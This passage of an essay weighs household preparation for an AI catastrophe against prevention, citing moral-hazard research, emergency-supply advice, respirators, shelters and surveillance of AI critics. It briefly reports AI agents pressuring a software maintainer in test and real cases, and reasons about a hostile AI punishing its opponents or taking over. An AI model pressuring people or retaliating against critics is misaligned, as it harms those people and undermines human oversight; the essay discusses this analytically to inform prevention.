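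Storing food does not obstruct an AI agent, and no AI system in these cases searched for people who had prepared for disaster, signed petitions or joined protests. Rawles's fear that his articles will make him a target therefore has little support in what AI systems have done so far. However, the tests were not designed to look for such behaviour. Each put a model in a situation with someone who could affect its work, and none told it about campaigners or people who had stored food. The agents in the real incidents had tasks that would be over in days, and a protest against AI development in general would not have stopped them from finishing. A system with long-term plans might treat a protest movement as an obstacle, and the behaviour of today's agents is weak evidence about how it would respond.

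Staying silent about AI would have done little to protect the people whom agents have pressured. The maintainer in AISI's case was safer because they examined the code and refused to let several apparent supporters rush the decision. A project can make such pressure less effective by requiring approval from two people who know each other, since an agent would then have to deceive both.

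## How preparation and fear of being noticed affect prevention

A household's private decisions about AI also affect other people. Someone who feels safe because they have stored food may stop pressing for safer AI, and fear of being noticed may keep others from pressing for it at all. In both cases fewer people push for prevention, which makes the disaster slightly more likely. Researchers seem to have barely studied this for AI, so most of the evidence comes from studies of pollution, climate change and Cold War fears of nuclear war.

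### Inverted quarantine

The sociologist Andrew Szasz described the first effect in his 2007 book *Shopping Our Way to Safety*. An ordinary quarantine isolates sick people to protect healthy ones. In Szasz's "inverted quarantine", healthy people isolate themselves from a danger that is everywhere, for example by drinking bottled water because they distrust the tap.

In UC Santa Cruz's *Environmental protection can't be bought* (2007), Szasz argues that products such as bottled water and organic food protect people less than they think. Americans paid roughly 1,000 times as much for bottled water as for tap water, although the rules for bottled water were less strict. People who always ate organic food had less pesticide in their bodies, but still had some. Szasz also argues that buying these products produces "political anesthesia", in which buyers think they have solved the problem and so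 feel less need to support a real clean-up. Szasz notes that Americans overwhelmingly said in surveys that they wanted clean air and water, yet for years the environment had not been among voters' main concerns.

That gap could have other causes, since voters may want clean water and still care more about jobs or war. Showing that shopping caused the gap would require comparing people who bought protection with similar people who didn't.

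Szasz's closest example to AI is the fallout shelter craze of 1961. That July, President Kennedy warned on television of a possible nuclear war and said that families outside the blast areas could survive if they had shelter. According to *Shop Till You Drop?*, Jeremy Lott's review of Szasz's book in The New Atlantis, Kennedy had a public programme in mind, but his speech created a market for private shelters overnight. *Life* magazine told readers that they could be among the 97% who would survive if they followed its advice. A theologian wrote in a Jesuit journal that a Christian could shoot a neighbour who tried to force his way into the shelter. Many families kept their shelters secret to avoid facing that choice.

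The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, then ambassador to India, objected to a draft government pamphlet that suggested waiting out the fallout at sea. He told Kennedy it was a design for "saving Republicans and sacrificing Democrats", because few car workers owned a cabin cruiser. The shelter craze lasted only a few months. Szasz says it ended when relations with the Soviet Union improved and people accepted that the shelters would fail.

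Szasz also thinks the rejection of shelters helped bring about later arms-control agreements. Lott thinks it just as likely that the Soviet government negotiated because it was alarmed that so many Americans were preparing to survive a war. There is little evidence for either explanation.

Lott makes a better objection, that people can protect themselves and still support collective action. When the ozone layer thinned in the 1970s and 1980s, public health campaigns urged people to wear sunscreen. Governments still severely restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which suggests that private protection doesn't reliably make people passive.

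This shows that protection does not always replace prevention, though a weaker tendency could still exist. Sunscreen was also an obviously incomplete solution, because it could not protect the food chains that many people expected to collapse. Stored food is an incomplete solution to loss of control, because it is useless if humans lose influence gradually and after most takeovers. People who understand this have little reason to relax, so the danger of political anaesthesia is greatest for those who believe shelter sellers' claims.

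### What surveys and experiments have found

Economists use the term moral hazard for a related problem, in which people take greater risks because they are protected from the consequences. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* gives the example of a shop owner with good theft insurance who takes less care to lock up at night. It also cites research linking health insurance to unhealthy behaviour, and studies suggesting that rebel groups take more deadly risks if they expect foreign powers to intervene on their side.

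The shop owner's carelessness makes a burglary more likely, but a family's store of rice does not make an AI system more dangerous. Storing rice can increase the shared risk only if the family then does less for prevention. Most families already do very little for prevention, which limits the harm from doing less.

Climate change is a closer comparison, because people can try to limit the warming (mitigation) or prepare for its effects (adaptation). *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory* cites earlier findings that paying more attention to adaptation, especially to new green technology, makes people less willing to help limit warming. It reports three experiments on the environmental behaviour of 1,500 university students, recruited online and at a university in Chongqing, China, in 2019. The researchers used messages designed to weaken this effect by changing how abstractly or concretely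 the students thought about the problem.

This supports Szasz to some extent, but students who read about new technology may relax because they expect engineers to deal with the problem, whereas a household that stocks its own cellar has not been told that anyone else is dealing with AI. Stated intentions are also a poor guide to how people vote or donate.

Surveys in Britain and Switzerland suggest the opposite. *Hand in Hand* examined who supports climate mitigation and adaptation policies. Attitudes to the environment or climate change, combined with climate scepticism, accounted for 37% of the variation in support for mitigation in one country and 54% in the other. Perceptions of risk separately accounted for 29% and 37%.

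In the British survey, people who were keener to address climate change supported both mitigation and adaptation policies more strongly. After allowing for scepticism, a person one standard deviation keener than average tended to be 0.32 standard deviations more supportive of mitigation and 0.23 more supportive of adaptation.

If AI is similar, people who store food because they fear AI will often also want laws to control it. But the surveys did not follow people before and after they took precautions. A worried person might both prepare and campaign, yet campaign less than if they had not prepared. The policies were also public measures, which people may think of differently from things they buy for themselves.

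Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether preparing for a loss of control makes people do less to prevent one. They could give a random half of a group of volunteers two weeks of supplies and some advice on AI-related emergencies, then invite everyone to sign a petition or give money to an AI safety organisation. If the people with supplies did less, that would be evidence that preparation replaces prevention. They might also do more, because checking the expiry dates on their food would remind them of the danger. Without such a test, there is no good reason to assume that a modest emergency kit makes anyone less active in prevention.

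### Developers who own shelters

Moral hazard applies better to AI developers than to households, because developers can increase the danger themselves. Suppose the head of a company values a risky project at 10 units, thinks it has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and would lose 150 units if it did. His expected loss is 15, so he cancels the project. If he believes that his bunker would save him from the whole loss in half of all disasters, his expected loss falls to 7.5 and he goes ahead, even though the project is just as dangerous to everyone outside the bunker.

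If he thinks the bunker would work in only one disaster in ten, his expected loss is 13.5 and he still cancels. The effect depends on how much he trusts the bunker, whether or not that trust is justified. Owning a shelter would not embolden an executive who accepted the argument that no shelter survives a hostile superintelligence.

Applying this to real people is conjecture. Nothing on record indicates that Altman or Zuckerberg has taken a risk with AI that he would have refused without a shelter. Money, competition and hope for the benefits of AI are enough to explain why they continue. The blog post *On AI Doom* recalls that Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark suggests a tolerance for risk, or a taste for dark jokes, and a bunker is not needed to explain either. Altman also backed a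 slowdown in September 2026, when he already had supplies and reinforced basements.

Developers might still be less alarmed than other people by the disasters that a shelter does protect against, such as a pandemic or a breakdown of public order. A board or regulator worried about this would do better to give the decision about a dangerous project to people who would share its consequences with everybody else, since banning private shelters would not do much.

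Some preparation increases the danger more directly. A person replying to *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* observes that the best financial preparation would be to invest in AI, grow rich as it improves and buy supplies later. They refuse to do this because they consider it deeply immoral to improve their own prospects by making human extinction more likely. A small investor has almost no effect on AI development, but the founder of an AI company who pays for a shelter with its profits is doing something similar on a much larger scale.

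### Preparing as a signal

Preparation might also help prevention by making warnings more credible. The same online post begins with its writer's complaint that people don't take warnings of an AI catastrophe seriously. The writer thinks there is a decent chance of one within about 20 years, but listeners often reply that someone who really believed this would behave differently. Learning to live without electricity or supply chains would show them that the writer was sincere.

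Economists call this a costly signal. An action is convincing evidence of a belief if people without the belief would rarely make the same sacrifice. Storing food is a weak signal. Suppose one person in ten expects an AI disaster, and that 40% of those people and 20% of everyone else keep a month's food at home. A visitor who sees a month's food should then raise their estimate of the chance that its owner expects an AI disaster from 10% to only about 18%, because so many people store food for other reasons. Quitting a job at an AI company over safety, as an Anthropic researcher did in September 2026, is much harder to explain any other way.

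According to the post, an AI researcher with a bunker may also seem less credible than one without, because people associate preppers with conspiracy theories. The writer suspects this is one reason people who expect an AI takeover rarely discuss how to survive it.

Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, and it probably depends on the audience. Friends who consider someone sensible may be persuaded by their preparations, while strangers who see a photograph of gas masks may laugh. At most, preparing shows that a person is sincere. It could also mislead people about the remedy, since a politician who sees worried people buying water filters may conclude that households can look after themselves.

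### The cost of silence

Rawles, a survivalist who fears that his articles have made him a target, advises his readers not to draw attention to themselves as he did. If one reader followed this advice, it would barely affect AI policy, but if everyone did, officials would think that hardly anyone objected.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 10,000 people privately want a law that would make AI safer, and each would lose 10,000 units in a catastrophe. Each person who publicly supports the law lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.0005 percentage points. All 10,000 also expect a future AI to punish 20 randomly chosen public supporters, who would each lose 100 units.

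| Public supporters | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Benefit to each of the 10,000 | Expected punishment for each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 points | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.1 points | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1 point | 100 | 1 |

With 2,000 supporters, each of them gains 100 units and expects to lose one. But a supporter who dropped out would still gain 99.95 units and would no longer risk punishment. A self-interested person would therefore keep quiet. If all 10,000 did so, nobody would gain anything. This is a collective-action problem, in which each person does better by leaving the work to others, although all of them would be better off if enough people did it.

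One person's voice is worth only 0.05 units to that person but 500 to the whole group. With 2,000 supporters, a person who cared about 20 others as much as about themselves would value their own voice at 1.05 units, just more than the expected loss of 1. People with children, friends and some concern for strangers may easily care that much.

The first people to speak face the greatest risk, and everyone who joins them makes the rest safer. An organiser could therefore collect signatures privately and publish them only once there were 2,000. This protection would fail if the AI could easily punish every supporter, since each would then expect to lose 100 units however many there were. But the example assumes that punishment is certain. If there were only a one in 1,000 chance of such an AI, even the first 20 supporters would each expect to lose just 0.1 units.

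In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", for example, employees spoke together and signed their own names. Readers can check who signed, and colleagues who agree learn that they are not alone. Two months later, Amodei publicly called for AI developers to slow down. The timing doesn't show that the letter influenced him, but a public letter gives executives and politicians something to respond to.

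Employees with leverage would be at risk from a hostile AI whether or not they signed. In the near term their employer is the more obvious threat, and whistleblower protections would help with that.

### Speaking before and after control is lost

Public opposition is most useful while people still control the institutions that could respond to it. Voters can replace a government, a court can order a company to stop, and a journalist can investigate a threat against a critic.

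Someone who speaks out before a takeover could still be punished for it afterward. But by the time a hostile AI could punish opponents freely, public pressure would come too late to stop it, so anyone who intends to speak out should do it early rather than wait for a safer moment.

People can also choose what to make visible. A campaigner can sign a letter without publishing a home address, or lobby a politician without mentioning stored food. Rawles treats staying quiet about one's supplies and about one's opinions as parts of the same discipline, but only silence about AI policy hinders prevention, because it removes a vote, a signature or an argument from the public debate.

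### Threats that nobody has made

In Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010, a future AI punishes people who knew it was possible and did not help create it. People who fear retaliation for opposing AI reason similarly when they obey a machine that no one has built and that has made no demands.

Decision theory offers a reason to refuse. In the strict sense, a threat is a plan to do something that costs the threatener and is worthwhile only because the victim may give in. Suppose an AI could commit itself to punishing past opponents. The commitment would pay only if

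q × N × b > k

where N is the number of possible opponents, q is the share of them who would keep quiet out of fear, b is what each one's silence is worth to the AI and k is the cost of carrying out the punishments. With 10,000 possible opponents, b of 2 and k of 1,000, the commitment pays only if more than 5% give in. If people are known to ignore such threats, q is zero and the AI has no reason to make them.

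Once the AI exists, punishing its opponents also cannot change whether they spoke out earlier. Fear of such punishment makes sense only if the AI would carry out a threat it never made because people in the past might have predicted that it would. Nobody today can predict an unbuilt system's decisions in that much detail, so people have no particular demand to obey.

The argument has limits. One person's refusal changes q by only a hundredth of a percentage point in this example, so it deters an AI only if many others refuse too. An AI might also punish old opponents to frighten people who were still resisting, and it would benefit from this regardless of what anyone had believed years earlier. It would also gain directly from attacking someone with leverage, and a policy of ignoring threats would not prevent that. The argument also doesn't show that people should defy a government that has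 already announced a punishment and can carry it out.

### Violence by opponents of AI

People who oppose AI already attract attention, and a few violent incidents have increased it. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. *On AI Doom* reports that the bomb got no further than a driveway gate. According to the federal complaint, Moreno-Gama then walked to OpenAI's headquarters and told security staff he meant to burn the building and kill anyone inside. He was reportedly carrying kerosene and a list of names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

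Four days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers". That attack seems to have had more to do with local opposition to construction than with fear of extinction.

Some people who expect an AI catastrophe have argued against violence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people should distrust their own reasoning when it tells them that a harmful act would serve the greater good. He argued that people easily find noble excuses for what they already want to do, so a firm rule against such acts is safer than judging each case separately. The argument applies well to someone who has convinced himself that killing one executive would save humanity, because he would be causing a certain death for a benefit that depends on a long chain of guesses.

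Matt, the blogger who wrote *On AI Doom*, puts the chance of human extinction in the medium term at about one in four. He calls the attack on Altman extreme, and proposes protection for whistleblowers, independent testing before release and agreements between governments that would take effect if AI passed certain danger points. But he thinks that if the world agreed to ban the most dangerous AI development, states might have to bomb a secret data centre after inspections and diplomacy had failed. Unlike a man with a petrol bomb, governments acting under a treaty could stop a project everywhere and would have to justify their actions to one another.

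Violence would also be unlikely to slow AI much. A company can replace its chief executive, and its rivals would keep working in the meantime. The attack in April could have killed a man who backed a slowdown five months later. Violence could also make peaceful campaigners look dangerous, and so drive away supporters needed for prevention.

The belief that AI might destroy humanity does not by itself make people violent. *On AI Doom* lists Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of a "really, really bad outcome" and Elon Musk's 20% chance of extinction, and both men run AI companies. Opposition to new technology has tended to turn violent when people saw the technology doing real harm and thought they had no lawful way to stop it. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports a similar concern that describing AI as disruptive and inevitable can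 make people desperate. Executives who tell the public that nothing can stop AI may therefore be adding to the danger they face.

### Surveillance of peaceful critics

Some American police were watching critics of AI before the April attacks. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a confidential bulletin from December 2025. It was written by the Philadelphia Police Department's fusion centre, an office where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. The centre's analysts had searched social media and concluded that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres.

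The analysts admitted that they had no specific information about any plan to attack a data centre in the area. Their examples included a person who wanted to "burn down" data centres, but also a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. They listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of risk, although the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and peaceful protest. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, objected that the bulletin linked people with legitimate and popular concerns to terrorism.

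The April attacks gave the police some reason to worry about violence, but they don't show that collecting jokes and protest notices would help prevent it. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that 52% of Americans worry about AI. Only a handful of people turn to violence, so knowing that someone shares this worry is almost no help in identifying who is dangerous. A list of home addresses or a threat against a named person is far stronger evidence.

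Krištopaitytė's main claim, stated in her headline, is that Anthropic is building a system to track activists. An AI company has good reason to look for threats against its staff, and it could limit such a system to that purpose. It could also use the system to keep files on people who had only criticised the company. Campaigners would need to know what data the company collected, how long it kept them and whether it shared them with the police.

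Pressure may also come from the federal government. Raw Story's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026) reports that President Trump has portrayed Americans who oppose AI and data centres as agents of China, and that a Justice Department warning has raised fears of prosecutions. Raw Story is a partisan site and was repeating another outlet's report, and a warning falls short of a criminal charge.

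In November 2026, Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups wanted the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure, like dams, nuclear facilities and hospitals. The change would make it easier for AI companies and federal agencies to share information about citizens. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the change, argues that nearly every other critical sector now relies on AI. Boguslaw's unnamed sources say the main effect would be more surveillance of individual critics. Both could be right, since a measure that protects power stations from sabotage could also give officials access to the messages of people who merely oppose a data centre.

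In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for alarming reports on groups that included opponents of fracking. Broad surveillance of AI's critics could do more harm than those reports did. If it convinced peaceful people that lawful protest was useless or dangerous, many would stop speaking out, and a few might conclude that violence was their only option.

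For someone deciding whether to speak out, trouble with the police, employers or governments is a better-documented concern than revenge by a future AI. Campaigners can reduce that risk by working with an established group, learning the local rules on protest, finding a lawyer before they need one and avoiding jokes about burning things down, which an analyst may read out of context.

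## Which supplies, skills and social ties help in a survivable disaster

In July 2026, a member of an online forum answered someone who had asked how to prepare for AI going badly wrong. The writer thinks preparing makes sense only for the "messy middle", where something terrible happens but a household's precautions can still do a lot of good, because preparation can't help if everyone dies and isn't needed if life goes on much as it does now.

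The writer has several events in mind: an AI-enabled pandemic far worse than COVID-19, cyberattacks on essential infrastructure, a rogue system that causes havoc online until someone contains it, large riots, and war or political instability connected with AI. Nobody knows which of these will happen, if any, so the writer looks for measures that are cheap, useful in many situations and don't depend on guessing right. Three make the list:

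- a reusable respirator with spare filters
- better computer security, including unique passwords, two-factor authentication, backups and a way for relatives to check one another's identity
- enough food, water, medicine and batteries for one or two weeks without normal services

People with plenty of money and space might store enough supplies for a month or two, though the writer thinks the extra benefit is less clear. All the preparation should take perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds. After that, the writer would go back to helping prevent a disaster.

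The argument is partly true by definition, because the messy middle consists of the futures in which preparing helps. It doesn't show how likely those futures are, or whether supplies, skills and social ties would help in them. Evidence on whether they help has to come from ordinary disasters.

### What governments tell households

In March 2025 the European Commission recommended that people be able to look after themselves for 72 hours. The Irish Times' *Stockpile 72 hours of supplies in case of disaster or attack* (2025) reports that the Commission had floods, fires, pandemics and military attacks in mind, and drew partly on German and Nordic plans. France already had a similar list of supplies, which according to Euronews (2025) includes food, water, medicines, a portable radio, a torch, spare batteries, chargers, cash and copies of important documents.

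Britain began a three-year campaign called "Be Ready" on 22 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) recommends three days' supplies, as France, Ireland and the Netherlands do. Madata, a Greek news site, reports that other countries recommend more, with about a week in Sweden and Norway and up to ten days in Germany. Sweden sent its civil-defence brochure, *In Case of Crisis or War*, to every household in 2024. Japan's disaster minister asks people to keep supplies for at least three days and ideally a week, and to include some kind of toilet, according to Business Today's *Japan and UK urge citizens to keep emergency supplies ready*.

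A government hopes to be able to help most people within roughly three days. Dan Jarvis, the British security minister, argues that households that can manage alone leave the emergency services free for those that can't. If a cyberattack damaged many power stations or payment systems at once, repairs could easily take longer than three days. A household worried about AI therefore has some reason to follow the Swedish or German advice, but it doesn't need different kinds of supplies.

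No government seems to have told households how to prepare for a loss of control of AI, though officials do mention AI as a cause of more ordinary problems, such as cyber incidents. *UK tells public to keep three days' emergency supplies at home* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Britain's defence secretary expects AI to make these incidents more common. He spoke after flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, forced some services offline. In the headline of *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

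The closest thing to AI-specific advice came from Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who suggested on 2 December 2026 that people might open a second bank account. Downing Street said this was his personal view, according to IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026).

### Loss of power, water or payments

Water is the most urgent supply and the most awkward to store. The British checklist, described in IBTimes UK's *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks* (2026), recommends three litres of drinking water per person per day, with more for cooking and washing. For drinking alone, a family of four needs 36 litres for three days and 168 litres for two weeks. The two-week supply weighs 168 kilograms, so in a small flat water will probably run out before food. Flood Re's *Floodmobile Flood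 Kit* says stored water stays safe to drink for 12 months.

The best food to store is food that the household already likes and that needs no cooking or refrigeration. Parents who use formula should keep some of the ready-to-feed kind, because they may be unable to boil water for the powder. London Loves Business' *‘No internet, no card payments and no power’* describes scripts that the British health department has written for radio broadcasts during a very long blackout. Without power, a fridge stays cold for about four hours, a full freezer keeps food frozen for up to 48 hours and a half-full one for 24. People should eat chilled and thawed food first, then bread, fruit and eggs, and tinned food last. According to one script, most healthy people come to no serious harm from eating less for a few days.

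Going without medicine can be more dangerous than missing a meal. Anyone who depends on refrigerated drugs or electrical medical equipment needs a plan for power cuts as well as stored food. In Britain, a free first step is to join the Priority Services Register, which gas, water and electricity companies use to identify customers who may need extra help. Families with children under five can also join, but registration doesn't guarantee that help will arrive.

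A battery or wind-up radio can receive instructions when phones and the internet are down. The BBC would broadcast these instructions from a secure studio with three days of food, fuel and water. Torches are safer than candles, and using a phone as a torch drains its battery.

The simplest backup for payments is cash in coins and small notes, since a shop without a working till may have no change. Cash helps only until it runs out, or until shops close or sell out. A second bank account can help when one bank's systems stop, but only if the two banks don't share those systems. Lloyds and Halifax, for example, belong to the same group. LHV Bank advises customers to check that the second bank has a separate licence, to use a different card network and to keep money in the account. The TechCentral.ie column *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* remarks that filling two accounts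 might be a problem. Neither account helps if the power is off or the whole card system fails.

Researchers have little direct evidence that household disaster kits improve outcomes. Uscher-Pines and colleagues argued in *Citizen Preparedness for Disasters* (2012) that official advice to Americans rested largely on conventional wisdom. Surveys measured how many people owned supplies, but not whether those people fared better. Tara Heagele later reported the same lack of evidence in *Lack of Evidence Supporting the Effectiveness of Disaster Supply Kits* (2016). The effect of kits is hard to study because researchers can't randomly expose households to disasters, and people who own kits may also be richer or more careful.

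The case for storing water doesn't depend on trials, because we already know that people die within days without water. The lack of trials matters more for long official lists, in which a whistle and a penknife may add little, and for claims about how many lives a national campaign would save.

### Cyberattack and impersonation

Thieves who steal a password from one website often try it on others. A password manager creates and remembers a different password for each account, so a stolen one opens only that account. Two-factor authentication also requires a code from an app or a small hardware key, which the thief would need too. Software updates fix known flaws, and a backup on a disconnected drive survives an attack that wipes or locks a computer. The forum writer would also keep offline copies of important documents and photographs.

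AI makes it easier to imitate a relative's voice or writing. The forum writer's defence is a family rule that nobody sends money or private information in response to an urgent message without checking through another channel. If a father gets a call in his daughter's voice asking for bail money, he hangs up and rings the number he already has for her. The thief can't answer that call unless he also controls her phone. The rule also fails if the father is frightened and skips the check, but a short practice call would make that less likely.

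These measures work for as long as people maintain them, but they protect only what a household controls. In November 2026 the British government said that AI tools had apparently enabled an attack on its Department for Work and Pensions. Claimants could not have stopped it, however strong their passwords were. The department took some services offline but was still paying benefits and pensions.

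The TechCentral.ie columnist describes warnings that AI might break the encryption that banks and governments rely on, and an open letter in which AI and internet companies urged organisations to adopt new methods. If the encryption were broken before organisations switched, strong passwords would help much less, but paper records would still be useful. The British Red Cross' *Prepare an emergency kit* includes written phone numbers and copies of insurance policies and birth certificates in a waterproof bag. Adding a recent bank statement would be sensible, because it might help someone prove what they had owned.

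### Pandemic and respirators

During a pandemic, stored food protects people mainly by letting them avoid shops. Two weeks' supply might get a household through the period when nobody yet knows how a disease spreads. It won't last through an epidemic of many months, so someone will eventually have to go out or accept deliveries.

The respirator is for those trips. The forum writer suggests a reusable rubber half-mask with P100 filters, at about £20 to £40. A P100 filter stops at least 99.97% of test particles, compared with 95% for the disposable N95. Fit matters more than this difference, because some air leaks in around the edges. American workplace regulators assume that even a properly fitted half-mask lets in about a tenth of the particles in the surrounding air.

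The wearer should therefore shave, buy the right size and learn to check the seal before an emergency. Adults in the same family may need different sizes, and these masks don't fit small children. The filters can last a long time against particles, but they need replacing if they are damaged or become hard to breathe through. A half-mask leaves the eyes uncovered, and one with a valve that releases unfiltered breath may not protect other people from an infected wearer.

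N95 respirators look less impressive in trials than in their filter ratings. *N95 Respirators vs Medical Masks for Preventing Influenza Among Health Care Personnel* (Radonovich et al., 2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,862 staff at American outpatient clinics to wear one or the other near patients with respiratory illness. Staff had laboratory-confirmed influenza in 8.2% of the seasons they used respirators and 7.2% of the seasons they used medical masks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

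The trial compared respirators with masks rather than with no mask, and the staff could still catch influenza at home or at lunch. The respirators were disposable rather than rubber. The trial is a good reason to doubt that owning a respirator makes much difference if people wear it only some of the time. But nobody seems to have tested how well a P100 mask would protect someone who wore it on every trip outside during a deadly pandemic.

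### Biological shelters

Some people want a room where they don't need a mask. A positive-pressure shelter has a fan that pushes outside air in through a filter. This keeps the pressure slightly higher inside than outside, so air leaks out through any gaps and germs don't drift in. Hospitals protect patients with very weak immune systems in much the same way.

The journalist Rob Price interviewed an AI researcher who was building his own shelter and asked to be called Henry because of the stigma attached to preppers. Henry's design uses a tent made for growing plants, with several HEPA filters, which stop at least 99.97% of very fine particles, in front of the air intake. He fills the tent with as much food and water as possible. He expected to pay less than $10,000, including three years' food, according to Huxiu, a Chinese site that carried a translation of Price's report. According to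 Huxiu's summary, he later decided to buy land in California for something more permanent.

Ulrik Horn, an entrepreneur in Stockholm, founded Fønix to sell ready-made shelters. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* gives the price as $39,000, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. Horn is particularly worried about mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, and expects AI to make it possible within five to ten years. Like other shelter sellers, he profits from alarm, so buyers should ask for independent tests.

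If a bad seal lets 1% of the incoming air bypass a shelter's filters, the shelter admits about 33 times as many particles as it would through one well-fitted HEPA filter. Adding more filters behind the same gap wouldn't help. HEPA filters also don't stop poisonous gases. The fan has to run continuously, and if it drew 50 watts, a 74 watt-hour phone power bank would run it for only about an hour and a half. A long stay therefore requires solar panels and large batteries, or a generator.

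Over three years, one person drinking three litres a day would also need nearly 3,300 litres of water, which is too much to store in a small tent. The occupants would need an outside water supply they could trust, somewhere to put their waste and a way to go in and out without bringing in germs.

No published trial seems to have followed people living in such a shelter for months. A shelter might work well against a pathogen that made its first victims visibly ill, but it could help against one that spread unnoticed, as in *AI 2027*, only if people were already inside. Vitalik Buterin's proposals for cleaner air in ordinary buildings would not depend on anyone recognising the danger in time.

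### Unrest and loss of income

In a riot or a breakdown of public order, supplies usually help most by letting a family stay home. With a week's food and medicine, the family can avoid crowded shops and wait for the streets to calm down. Staying home fails if the home itself is in danger, for example from fire. A friend or relative in another district who has agreed to take the family in may then help more than a stronger door. The family should arrange this and choose a meeting place in advance, because phones may not work. If it has to leave, it should go before the roads close.

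Stored food also helps a little when a household loses its income. The household can eat from the cupboard for two weeks and spend the grocery money on rent. Lower regular bills make savings last longer, and friends may know of work or have a spare room. These things can support one person who loses a job until they find another, but they would be far less useful if AI had taken over most paid work and friends had lost their jobs too.

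### Neighbours and other social ties

Neighbours can help in the first minutes of a disaster, often before emergency services arrive. British officials encourage neighbours to swap contact details and discuss what they could share. Bishops Lydeard Parish Council's *Be Prepared Leaflet* (2025) suggests planning to check on neighbours, particularly if the power goes out. Talking to neighbours beforehand costs nothing, and people can learn that an elderly man needs a lift or that the woman upstairs is a nurse.

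*The Physical and Social Determinants of Mortality in the 3.11 Tsunami*, by Daniel Aldrich and Yasuyuki Sawada (2015), compares 133 towns, villages and cities in north-eastern Japan after the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami. The share of residents who died ranged from zero to about 10%. Higher waves killed more people, but places with stronger social ties lost fewer people after allowing for other differences. A plausible reason is that people had time between the earthquake and the waves to knock on doors and carry those who couldn't walk.

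The study compared whole towns and measured trust indirectly. It can't prove that getting to know one's neighbours would save a particular family, since close-knit towns may differ from others in ways it didn't measure. Still, it provides evidence about deaths, which research on emergency kits mostly lacks.

Close communities can also leave people out. In *Building Resilience* (2012), Aldrich describes villages in southern India where well-connected residents got help after the 2004 tsunami, while members of the lowest castes often did not. Someone new to an area or with a reputation for being difficult can't count on being included.

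In a pandemic, visiting may spread the disease, but neighbours can still leave food at a door, lend a spare thermometer or phone someone who is isolating alone. These arrangements work best between people who already know each other. Preppers who hide their supplies from everyone nearby make such arrangements harder to form. A family can keep private how much it has stored and still offer to check on the people next door.

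### Skills that work without networks

The most useful practical skills after a disaster are those that people need within days and that require little equipment. Many impressive survival skills don't meet both conditions. Hunting, for example, can feed a few people in a remote area, but if thousands of city residents tried it, they would soon use up the animals nearby.

| Skill | What it can do | What limits it |
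|---|---|---|
| First aid | Stop heavy bleeding or restart breathing while an ambulance is delayed | People forget it without practice, and serious injuries still need a hospital |
| Making water safe | Boiling for a minute kills germs, or three minutes at high altitude | It takes fuel and doesn't remove chemicals |
| Treating dehydration | Six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt in a litre of clean water replace lost fluid | Severe cases need medical care |
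| Shutting off gas, water and electricity | Prevents fires and floods in a damaged home | Someone has to know where the valves and switches are |
| Basic repairs | Keep a bicycle, a stove or a leaking roof usable | Spare parts run out |
| Growing food | Adds to the diet in a long shortage | It takes land, seeds and months |

Growing food is the skill people are most likely to overestimate. Potatoes provide about 770 calories per kilogram, so a person living on nothing else would need about 2.6 kilograms a day, or about 950 a year. Few gardens can produce that much for each member of a family, and a beginner will lose part of the crop. Gardening experience would still help over several years, but stored food has to last until the first harvest.

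The first four skills in the table take a weekend or less to learn. At least two members of a household should learn them, since the one who took the first-aid course may be the one who gets hurt. Printed instructions cost little and help people who don't remember how to treat a burn and can't look it up because the network is down.

### When preparation does harm

A camping stove or generator used indoors can kill a whole family with carbon monoxide, a gas they can't smell. People should use both outside and keep a battery-powered carbon monoxide alarm.

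Firearms are a larger risk. *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert et al., 2020) followed more than 26 million adults. Men who owned handguns were about eight times as likely as other men to die by firearm suicide, and women who owned them were about 35 times as likely as other women. Some people bought a gun intending to kill themselves, which exaggerates the gun's effect, but more than half of the owners' firearm suicides happened over a year after they first bought a handgun. In a later study, many of the same researchers found that people who lived with a handgun owner were over twice as likely to die by homicide as people who did not.

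For most households, buying a gun is a poor precaution against unrest during an AI disaster. The unrest might last a week or never come, but the gun would be in the house every day, including days when someone there is drunk, desperate or violent. Nobody has measured how many lives guns would save in such a disaster. People who already own a gun for another reason can reduce the danger by locking it up unloaded and storing the ammunition separately.

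Moving to a remote place for safety has a similar daily drawback. It may help in a pandemic or a riot, but it puts people further from hospitals, work and the friends who might look after them. The writer Margaret Killjoy is interested in preparedness, but in her *Governments Are Telling Their Citizens to Get Ready for Disaster* (2026) she dismisses building up a private supply while distrusting everyone else as old-fashioned and not useful.

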